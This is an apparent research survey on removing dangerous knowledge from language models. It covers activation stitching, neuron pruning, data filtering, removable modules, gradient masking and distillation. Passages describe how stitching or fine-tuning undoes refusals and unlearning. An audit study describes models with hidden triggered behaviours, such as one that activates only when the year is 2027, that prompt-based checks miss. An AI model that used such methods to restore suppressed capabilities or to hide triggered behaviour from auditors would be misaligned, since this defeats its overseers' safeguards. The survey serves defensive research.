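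An increase of that size can easily suppress an answer. Suppose a neuron normally lowers the score of the right token by 0.2. At 50 times its usual activation, it lowers the score by 10. Because the model turns scores into probabilities with an exponential, the neuron makes that token about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, times less likely relative to tokens it doesn't affect.

Either mechanism could be the shared obstacle that retraining removed in Deeb and Roger's test, since a single shift or a small group of overactive neurons can block access to many facts.

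### Borrowing the original model's activations

Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, use a different method, which they call activation stitching. They run a model and its fine-tuned version on the same prompt. At one chosen layer, they replace the fine-tuned model's activations with the original's for every token. The fine-tuned model's remaining layers then finish the calculation.

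They tried stitching on six pairs of models, each with a base model and a version trained to be safe and helpful. Stitching reduced Mistral-7B's refusals of harmful requests almost to zero. The depth needed to bring refusals halfway down to the base model's level varied widely. It was about 31% of the layers in Mistral-7B and about 88% in a version of Llama 3.1. The replies mostly remained fluent, except with Llama-2-7B, where about half were gibberish or otherwise made no real attempt to answer. Sharma and Trivedi report that a single stitch can also bring back knowledge that a model had unlearned.

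That result needs care, because the original model may have supplied the knowledge. With $L$ layers and a stitch after layer $\ell$, the calculation uses

$$\underbrace{\theta_0^{(1)}, \ldots, \theta_0^{(\ell)}}_{\text{original model}},\;\; \underbrace{\theta_u^{(\ell+1)}, \ldots, \theta_u^{(L)}}_{\text{unlearned model}}$$

where $\theta_0$ and $\theta_u$ are the two models' weights. Suppose there are 32 layers, and the original model has retrieved the fact by layer 12. If the stitch comes after layer 16, the answer arrives with the borrowed activations, and the unlearned model only has to put it into words. It would pass this test even if it had lost the fact completely. A stitch after layer 4 is better evidence, because the unlearned model's own layers would then have to do the retrieving. After layer 31 the original has done nearly all the work, and the result means very little.

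The developer could also stitch the original's activations into a never-exposed model at the same layer. If that model gives the answer just as often, the knowledge came from the original. The two models would have to share starting weights, since separately trained models generally represent the same information in different ways. TOFU's reference models would be suitable because they come from fine-tuning the same base model.

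Sharma and Trivedi add that a successful stitch doesn't show where fine-tuning changed the model. The change may be in the layers that the stitch replaced, or partly in later layers whose effect was too weak to override the borrowed activations. When they stitched in the opposite direction, from the fine-tuned model into the base model, some behaviours needed many more fine-tuned layers to appear than they had needed to disappear.

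Stitching has little practical value as an attack on unlearning because it requires the original model, and anyone who has that can ask it the question directly. It may be more useful in defence, as a way to strengthen suppression, though it doesn't remove the suppressed capability. Sharma and Trivedi trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to keep refusing even with its predecessor's activations stitched in, and its refusal rate on unfamiliar jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) rose from 54.8% to 95.4%.

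### Deleting a capability by its location

If researchers could find where a capability is, they might delete that part and leave the rest alone. One early approach, selective pruning, gives each neuron a score such as

$$\text{score}_i = \frac{\text{activity of neuron } i \text{ on the forget set}}{\text{activity of neuron } i \text{ on the retain set}}$$

and sets the highest-scoring neurons to zero. Removing a stably inactive neuron is always safe, but these neurons are live, and a high score means only that the unwanted subject uses them more than other subjects do. Whatever they contributed elsewhere is lost too.

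*Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models* looked for more precise targets. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that splits a model's activations into many features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. The study found biology-related features in two small Gemma models and used them to make the models fail some of WMDP's biology questions. Setting these features to zero was ineffective, so the study made them negative, which pushes the activations in the opposite direction. Using several features at once covered more topics, but the side effects were at least as large as RMU's.

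Setting a feature to zero is the closest equivalent here to deleting a function. If the features had held the knowledge, zeroing them should have been enough to remove it. The study had to set them to negative values instead, which suggests that it was disrupting the answers, much as RMU does. The features may have indicated that a text was about biology without containing the facts.

Location methods also need a comparison with edits made elsewhere. If changing a thousand chosen weights makes a model forget something, the choice helped only if changing a thousand random ones has less effect. Proud and Fram made such comparisons for four methods on small models. Three of them, VPD, tPD and PISCES, picked out particular weights or features, and the fourth reset the starting numbers for the tokens in a name. Each method either failed to beat an untargeted edit or gave an unclear result against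 edits at random places. The methods with unclear results may have a small benefit, but a developer couldn't base a safety claim on those results.

Shone and Dunlap can read what individual neurons do, but deletions can still fail because a fact can be spread across many neurons. 凤凰网 reports that for 15 of 18 test facts, removing each one took changes to between 44 and 273 neurons. According to Shone and Dunlap, these neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact, and the model could recall it by several paths. A deletion that cuts one path can leave the others working.

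Even after a fact is successfully deleted, a model can still give a related answer. When researchers intervened on the neurons that helped Llama name Gabriel García Márquez as the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer. It evidently still had enough related information to produce a plausible substitute. If the deleted information concerned a dangerous subject, the related information left behind could itself be useful to an attacker.

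A capability involves many facts. If virology consisted of 1,000 facts that each used 150 neurons, and no two facts shared a neuron, it would take up 150,000 neurons, about a third of a model with 460,000. If the facts share neurons, the total is smaller, but each neuron then has more functions, and some of these are likely to be harmless, such as recalling the author of a Gospel.

Unlearning seems to block access to knowledge through fewer neurons than the knowledge itself occupies. Resetting a few dozen neurons brought back some answers, while removing a single fact usually took more. The two figures come from different experiments, so the comparison is rough, but the difference would explain why undoing an unlearning method is so much easier than finding and deleting the knowledge it was supposed to remove.

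### What it means to find nothing

Finding a trace of virology in a model doesn't by itself show that the model can do virology. A neuron that responds to the subject may only recognize it. To show that the model has the ability, the researcher has to change something inside it and see correct answers return, without supplying those answers. Removing the disturbance brought correct answers back in this way. One such result refutes a claim that the knowledge is absent, just as one revealing reply refutes a claim that it's unreachable.

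A search that finds nothing supports the opposite claim only as far as the search was complete. In a very small network it can be. Imagine one that receives the name of a country and gives a score to each of four cities:

| Version | What "France" adds to Paris | Score for Paris | Score for each other city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Blocked | 5, and −8 from a second neuron | −3 | 0 |
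| Reversed | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Never exposed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The blocked and reversed versions always give the same scores, so no prompt can distinguish them, but inspecting their weights can. Someone who doesn't know the capital of France can find it by deleting the second neuron from the blocked version. The reversed version has no such neuron, but it still reveals the answer because Paris is the only city with a negative score. Nothing in the last version singles out Paris, and someone who checks every weight can prove that the fact is absent.

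Nobody can yet fully explain a large model's internals. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, provides the most detailed evidence on how much researchers can explain. The researchers had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Using only a neuron's description, another model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced it with a simulation based on its description. At high activations, the simulation repaired 73% of the recoverable damage.

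That is impressive for a few sentences of English, but the description left out a quarter of the effect. Some neurons also have a second, rarer role. For example, one usually deals with Colorado but occasionally deals with tornadoes. An inspector who read only the main description would miss the tornadoes, and could just as easily overlook a dangerous capability that the model seldom uses.

Tigges and colleagues also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each run raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Different neurons are weak on different texts, so this doesn't mean that 92.2% of the neurons are dead code. Past activations also don't show everything a neuron can do. The agents used the descriptions to write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Like the server's ten years of logs, that collection lacked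 some inputs that somebody could write on purpose.

The value of a clean inspection depends on how often the same inspection finds something that is known to be there. Shone and Dunlap measured this in a blind trial. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 the job of auditing 68 small add-ons to language models. Of these, 58 had introduced a hidden behaviour and 10 were clean. 凤凰网 gives the results for the 58, each of which the auditor examined three times with each set of tools:

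| What the auditor could use | Hidden behaviour identified |
|---|---|
| The model's replies | 40% |
| Replies, and pushing the model along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most | 61% |
| Both of these, and readings from neurons | 75% |

One of the models talked about Israeli food only when the year was 2027. None of the audit prompts mentioned 2027, so the behaviour never appeared, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it all three times. Inspection can evidently reveal behaviour that the prompts don't trigger.

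It still failed in a quarter of the audits. Suppose a model is as likely as not to have a hidden behaviour, and the auditor reports that it's clean. If all the failures were reports of this kind, and the auditor never raised a false alarm, the probability of a hidden behaviour would fall from 50% to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.25}{0.5 \times 0.25 + 0.5 \times 1} = 20\%$$

This is useful evidence but far from proof. The trial was also easier in one respect than checking an unlearned model, because the hidden behaviours came from fine-tuning and the auditor could look for what had changed. Knowledge that has survived unlearning lies largely in what didn't change, which leaves much more to search.

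Researchers disagree about how close the field is to a complete account of a model. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, proposes as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. He argues that the field misread early evidence as showing that networks pack unrelated concepts together arbitrarily. Meanwhile, two of the largest interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced such a change at Google DeepMind, and Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) describes one at Anthropic.

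Anthropic's team had long aimed to break a model down into understandable parts and explain how they work together. Lindsey writes that a complete account has proved difficult, and that the team now favours work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. The change is partly due to current models already needing monitoring and investigation, so it doesn't mean the old aim is impossible. The team's tools for translating internal activity into text already support monitors that Anthropic uses, but it doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

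Even if Cammarata's hypothesis is right, it wouldn't be enough to prove that a model lacks a capability. Explaining 99% of the neurons in a model with 460,000 would leave 4,600 unexplained, and Shone and Dunlap needed to change no more than 273 neurons to remove most of the facts they tested.

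## Models built so that a capability is missing or detachable

A programmer who knows in advance that some customers mustn't have the e-mail feature can leave it out when building the photo program. In C this takes two marker lines around the code:

```
#ifdef WITH_EMAIL
    ... code for share() ...
#endif
```

Unless the programmer sets the option `WITH_EMAIL`, the compiler ignores the code between the markers, so it doesn't need to prove that the code is dead. If a forgotten keyboard shortcut still calls `share()`, the build normally stops with an error.

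Several research groups have tried to build language models in which a capability is missing or can be removed. Some remove the unwanted material before training. Others confine what the model learns from it to a part of the network that they can delete. Unlike a software build, training produces no error when some of the material is missed.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text related to biological weapons from the training data. They used a language model to compile a list of telltale terms from 24,453 scientific documents. Training documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, stayed in. A small classifier then sorted the rest by their content, so a page advising people to cover their coughs could stay even if it mentioned pathogens. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing needed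 for training. In a stricter version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms, about 8.4% of the main training set.

Researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering the data. The unfiltered model answered about half of WMDP's biology questions correctly. On a version of the test that didn't show the multiple-choice options, the filtered models did no better than chance, with no apparent loss outside biology.

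O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the kind of text the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training throughout, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text didn't raise the filtered models' scores either, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a suppression method that, like RMU, scrambles a model's activations on a chosen subject.

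A filtered model was never trained on the removed documents, so an attacker has to teach it virology from the start, which takes a lot of text. If the removed documents were of average length, the strict filter removed about 47 billion tokens, roughly 150 times as many as the attack added.

In the 2025 University of Oxford press release *Study finds filtered data stops openly available AI models performing dangerous*, Stephen Casper said that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That is too strong, because a capable model can learn virology from enough text. O'Brien and colleagues are more careful in the paper itself, where they point out that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands more. They expect good training data to be harder to obtain than the extra steps.

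The claim that a capability is absent also depends on how much the filter missed. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that this filter caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of what it flagged was hazardous. If those rates held for the whole training set, about 76,000 hazardous documents in every 100 million would have passed the filter. These models evidently learned little from them. Shilov and colleagues worry that larger models, which learn more from each example, could pick up dangerous capabilities from a similar number of missed documents.

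Filtering training data seems to work better for keeping knowledge out of a model than for preventing behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues also tested models that another group had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text. These models weren't consistently harder to fine-tune into harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that answering a virology question requires precise facts found in few documents, while writing abusive text doesn't.

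Some developers have filtered hazardous material out of the training data for released models. OpenAI wrote in the model card for gpt-oss, its open-weight model, that it had filtered the pre-training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025). Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that OpenAI had hinted at some filtering for GPT-4o too. But none of the developers that reported filtering had described their method, how much they removed or precisely what difference it made, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the study. Without those details, an outsider can't tell whether a model lacks the knowledge or just has less of it.

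### Keeping a subject in a removable module

Filtering produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities, so a developer who also wants a version for virologists has to train a second model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, present a way to get both from one training run. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds several small blocks of neurons to each layer, beside the usual large one. Each small block, or module, is for one sensitive subject. If $E_1$ is the large block and $E_2, \ldots, E_N$ are the modules, the combined output is

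$$h_{\text{out}} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

The large block always runs, so $m_1 = 1$. Every other $m_i$ is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. To remove virology, the developer sets the virology module's $m_i$ to 0 in every layer or deletes the module from the file.

During training, the subject of each batch of text determines which parts run and which parts learn. The core is everything outside the modules:

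| Text | Parts that run | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| General | Core, and sometimes one random module | All parts that run |
| Virology | Core and virology module | The module always, the core with probability $p$ |

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes GRAM in its main text as freezing the general-purpose weights while the module learns. This is the case $p = 0$, in which virology text could never change the core. In the main experiments, however, $p$ was 0.3 for a small model trained on children's stories and 0.5 for larger models, so the core learned directly from a good part of the text whose knowledge the modules were supposed to contain.

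Roland and colleagues began with a 26-million-parameter model and two million stories on 48 topics, four of which had modules. In one example, a boy wakes before dawn to a strange whirring noise. The model continued the story with a small alien when the module for alien encounters was on, and with tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

Roland and colleagues then trained an 800-million-parameter model on web pages, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each of the four modules can be switched on or off, which gives $2^4 = 16$ versions. Switching modules off removed the corresponding subjects about as well as filtering the training data did. They had to train five models to produce five of the versions by filtering, which took five times as much compute.

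### How much stays in the core

A deleted module certainly doesn't run, but this doesn't establish that the model has lost the skill, because the core may have learned some of it too. Roland and colleagues measure what is left by how well the model predicts text on the subject. They first train an ordinary model on all the data and record how its loss falls. Let $s(\ell)$ be the training step at which the ordinary model reached loss $\ell$. The *compute ratio* is

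$$\text{CR} = \frac{s(\text{loss of the modified model})}{s(\text{final loss of the ordinary model})}$$

Suppose the ordinary model trained for 10,000 steps. If the modified model predicts a topic only as well as the ordinary one did after 6,100 steps, its ratio is 0.61.

GRAM scored 0.61 on stories about a deadline or time limit when only the alien module was on. This score is a ratio of training steps, so it doesn't mean that the model kept 61% of a skill. Loss falls fast early in training and slowly later, so a large difference in steps can correspond to a small difference in loss. If loss were proportional to $s^{-0.1}$, where $s$ is the number of steps, a ratio of 0.61 would mean a loss only about 5% higher than the ordinary model's.

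A model trained without any of the deadline stories scored 0.65. Deadline stories share most of their vocabulary, grammar and plots with other stories, so a model can predict them fairly well without being trained on any. GRAM's score of 0.61 is therefore not evidence of leftover knowledge.

But a model can match the outputs of one never trained on the unwanted material and still relearn that material much faster, as Lee and colleagues' bilingual model did. Roland and colleagues therefore retrained their story models briefly on 128 passages from each dropped topic. The table gives average compute ratios. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that makes the model as uncertain as possible about the data it is meant to forget.

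| Model | General stories | Dropped topics | Dropped topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM, $p = 0$ | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| GRAM, $p = 0.3$ | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| GRAM, $p = 1$ | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

At the setting Roland and colleagues chose, GRAM relearned the dropped topics no better than the filtered models did, while relearning almost completely reversed MaxEnt's suppression. At $p = 1$, where text on the sensitive topics always changed the core, deleting the modules gave little more protection than MaxEnt did.

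The close match at $p = 0.3$ may slightly overstate how well GRAM keeps the dropped topics out of its core. Raising $p$ from 0 to 0.3 raised the score on dropped topics by 0.08 but the score on general stories by only 0.04, which suggests that the core learned something specific to those topics. GRAM's core was also slightly worse than the filtered models at stories in general, which could have offset this leak in the comparison. The developer has a reason to accept some leakage, because the same updates make the core better at everything else.

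Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM's results stayed close to filtering's at every size, and the gap between dropped and kept subjects widened as the models grew. Larger models also seemed to resist retraining better, but the attack used about half a million tokens per subject at every size. That was about 22% of the text on each subject in the smallest model's training data and 0.2% in the largest's. An attacker with a fixed supply of text would have a harder time with the larger model, but the experiment doesn't show what would happen if that supply grew with the model. Roland and colleagues expect even filtered models to recover partly under a much larger attack.

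A stricter alternative is to train the core on filtered data alone, freeze it, and then add a small adapter for each sensitive subject. An adapter is a set of extra weights that adjusts the existing layers. Removing it leaves the original core, which was never trained on the subject. In the 800-million-parameter tests, using one adapter at a time worked about as well as GRAM, but performance generally got worse when several were on together.

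Switching a module off is also weaker than deleting it. A company that hosts the model would keep the virology module on its servers for approved users. Setting $m_i$ by mistake would then restore the capability at once, without retraining, much as a flag brought Power Peg back at Knight Capital. For an open-weight release, the developer would have to delete the module from the file.

Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, hasn't used it in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. The tests measured only how well the models predicted text, not whether they could carry out a task. Some dangerous capabilities may also be so entangled with general knowledge that neither GRAM nor filtering can separate them.

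### Text with missing labels

Filtering and GRAM both rely on labels. If nobody has marked a virology paper as virology, a filter lets it through and the whole model learns from it. Shilov and colleagues developed selective gradient masking partly to deal with this problem. It reserves a small part of an ordinary network for the unwanted subject. In their largest experiment, they reserved 64 of 4,096 neurons and one of 32 attention heads (the components that carry information from one token to another) in each layer.

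Training treats each text according to its label:

- Text labelled as unwanted runs through the whole network but changes only the reserved part.
- Some of the text labelled as harmless runs with the reserved part set to zero, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
- All other text trains the whole network in the usual way.

At the end, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero for good.

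Unlabelled text on the unwanted subject can change any weight. In practice, it mostly changes the reserved part. Once labelled examples have taught those neurons Spanish, for instance, they do much of the work of predicting Spanish, so further Spanish text mainly adjusts them. Shilov and colleagues measured this with a model of 64 million parameters that read stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After they zeroed the reserved part, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it. They call the ratio *leakage*:

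$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007$$

For a filter, leakage is 1 by definition, because the model learns normally from everything the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, but that range is very small.

GRAM showed a similar advantage when Roland and colleagues hid half of the labels. Its compute ratio on the dropped subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. A removable part can therefore work better than filtering when labels are incomplete.

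Shilov and colleagues also removed biology from a model of 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. They then fine-tuned it until it predicted biology as well as a model trained on everything:

| Method | Biology tokens needed to recover |
|---|---|
| RMU | 13 million |
| Filter that removes biology articles | 85 million |
| Filter that also removes medicine, chemistry and environment | 92 million |
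| Selective gradient masking | 92 million |

The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so relearning took about two-thirds as much biology as the model had originally seen. After RMU, relearning took less than a tenth of the original amount. The masked model may have relearned more slowly than the model trained with the weaker filter partly because it was slightly worse in general. When Shilov and colleagues allowed for this, the two models recovered at similar rates in the later stages.

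Masking reduced computing efficiency by 5% to 6%, meaning that an ordinary model could have reached the same general performance with that much less training. The extra training is far less than a second model would require, but it is still a considerable expense for a company whose training runs are already enormous.

### Copying a model into a fresh network

GRAM and selective gradient masking require the developer to choose the sensitive subjects before training. Lee and colleagues' method starts from a finished model. It resembles clean-room rewriting, in which programmers write a replacement for a program from a description of what it does, without looking at its code. A hidden function that the description leaves out doesn't get into the new program.

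Developers normally have no model that was never exposed to the unwanted skill, so Lee and colleagues also tried copying one that had been exposed and then put through unlearning. They suppressed the skill with an ordinary unlearning method, then trained a network with random initial weights to reproduce the resulting model's token probabilities. This is called *distillation*, and companies already use it to make smaller and cheaper models.

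Copies trained on the unlearned models' outputs relearned Korean, or multiplication and division, much more slowly than the unlearned models did. In some cases they were nearly as slow as a model trained on filtered data. The unlearned model still had the skill in its weights, but the copy was trained only on its outputs, where the skill hardly showed.

Any part of the skill that the suppressed model still shows can pass into the copy, so the result depends on how well the skill was suppressed. In the arithmetic test, MaxEnt produced a model that solved 80% of the wanted problems and 1.3% of the unwanted ones. RMU produced one that solved 62% and 6.8%, and the copy of the RMU model was less resistant to relearning.

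Starting from random weights is expensive because the new network has to relearn everything. A cheaper version, UNDO, damages the unlearned model's weights and then trains the damaged model to copy the undamaged one:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is a set of random weights, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to destroy, and $\beta$ scales the noise. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, every weight shrinks to 40% of its value and receives a little noise. With both set to 1, nothing of the old model remains. More damage made relearning slower, but repairing the model took more compute.

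At its strongest setting, UNDO made models as resistant to relearning as retraining on perfectly filtered data did, and it used 60% to 80% as much compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires classifying all of it.

These figures come from small models that Lee and colleagues trained themselves. When they applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, an existing open-weight model, it held up better against retraining on WMDP's subjects than it did after unlearning alone. But its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. They attribute this to too little repair, since the text they used for copying was only 0.015% of the model's original training data, compared with 20% to 35% in the small experiments. A company with its own training data and enough computing could repair the model more thoroughly,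 though nobody has published such a test on a frontier model.

### Knowledge from the prompt and from tools

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well filtered models use knowledge supplied in the prompt. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for one who had the abstract. With the abstract in the prompt, both the filtered models and the unfiltered model did well.

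Circuit breaking helped more here than filtering alone. Filtered models with circuit breaking resisted answering even when the answer was in the prompt, because circuit breaking disrupts any processing of the subject, wherever the information comes from. O'Brien and colleagues then combined fine-tuning with the abstracts, and none of the defences held. The fine-tuning presumably undid the circuit breaking, and the abstracts then supplied the knowledge that filtering had kept out.

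A model with a search tool can find the abstract itself, so the user doesn't have to know which paper to look for. Shilov and colleagues expect selective gradient masking to have the same weakness as filtering.

In an online discussion of GRAM, a reader asked whether the method would still help once models can keep learning after release and work out missing knowledge. One reply was that a model would need to read millions of tokens of virology to catch up, so keeping the subject out of its weights at least makes the knowledge harder to regain. This argument is stronger for a broad skill than for a single fact. A model can answer a question about a paper's main result after reading the abstract, but the abstract won't give it the background to notice that an experiment is going wrong.

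### Conclusions from facts that remain

A model may also be able to work out a missing fact from others it still knows. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the Harry Potter books. A model that has forgotten that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings can still infer this if it knows that Arthur Weasley is the father of both.

To block this conclusion, a developer has to break every chain of facts that leads to it. Removing the fact that Arthur is Ginny's father isn't enough if the model can still recall that Molly is the mother of both children. The developer could remove the facts about both of Ginny's parents, but then the model couldn't answer harmless questions about her family. Wang and colleagues look for the set of facts with the lowest total weight that breaks all the known chains, a problem called minimum cut. They give a fact more weight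 when the model's confidence in it is higher.

They tested this on two open-weight models, using 100 facts from the books for each model. The table gives results for Gemma4-31B-Base, unlearned with NPO and a term to protect other knowledge. The first score is 0 if the chains are as strong as before and 1 if all of them are broken.

| Facts to unlearn | Chains broken | Nearby facts with unchanged answers | Reasoning test |
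|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 target facts | 0.387 | 92.6% | 77.8% |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 0.999 | 19.6% | 66.2% |
| Targets and the minimum cut | 0.583 | 84.4% | 74.4% |

Removing all the supporting facts worked almost perfectly but changed the model's answers to about four in five questions about nearby facts. The minimum cut did much less damage but left many chains usable. Results varied between models. In Qwen3.5-27B, unlearning the targets alone with gradient ascent scored 0.799, evidently because it also damaged many supporting facts.

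The score measures whether the premises remain, not whether the model would combine them when asked. Wang and colleagues also tested only unlearned models. Filtered models should have the same problem, because a filter checks each document separately. It can remove every paper that states a dangerous conclusion and keep harmless ones that together imply it. The same filter might protect less in a more capable model, which would infer more from the remaining papers.

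### The weights and the system around them

Suppose someone connects Lee and colleagues' model that never learned multiplication to a calculator, and trains it to send the calculator every multiplication problem. The model's weights still contain no skill at multiplying, but the system gets $37 \times 48$ right every time. Users can still reach the capability because what they can reach depends on everything that runs when they send a prompt, not only on the weights.

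For a hosted model, the risk of misuse depends on the whole system, including the model's tools. The developer decides which tools the model can use, and can block searches for dangerous subjects or screen the pages that come back. A prompt test should run with all the tools connected, because a filtered model that fails every virology question on its own may pass with a search engine.

The developer of an open-weight model controls only the weights. Whoever downloads them can add a search engine, a library of papers or another model, so the developer can't promise anything about the finished system. The developer can still measure how much less such a system can do with the filtered model than with an unfiltered one. On O'Brien and colleagues' questions, the difference largely disappeared once the prompt included the abstract. Filtering should matter more when the knowledge is hard to find,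 or when using it takes an understanding of the subject that a few pages can't supply.
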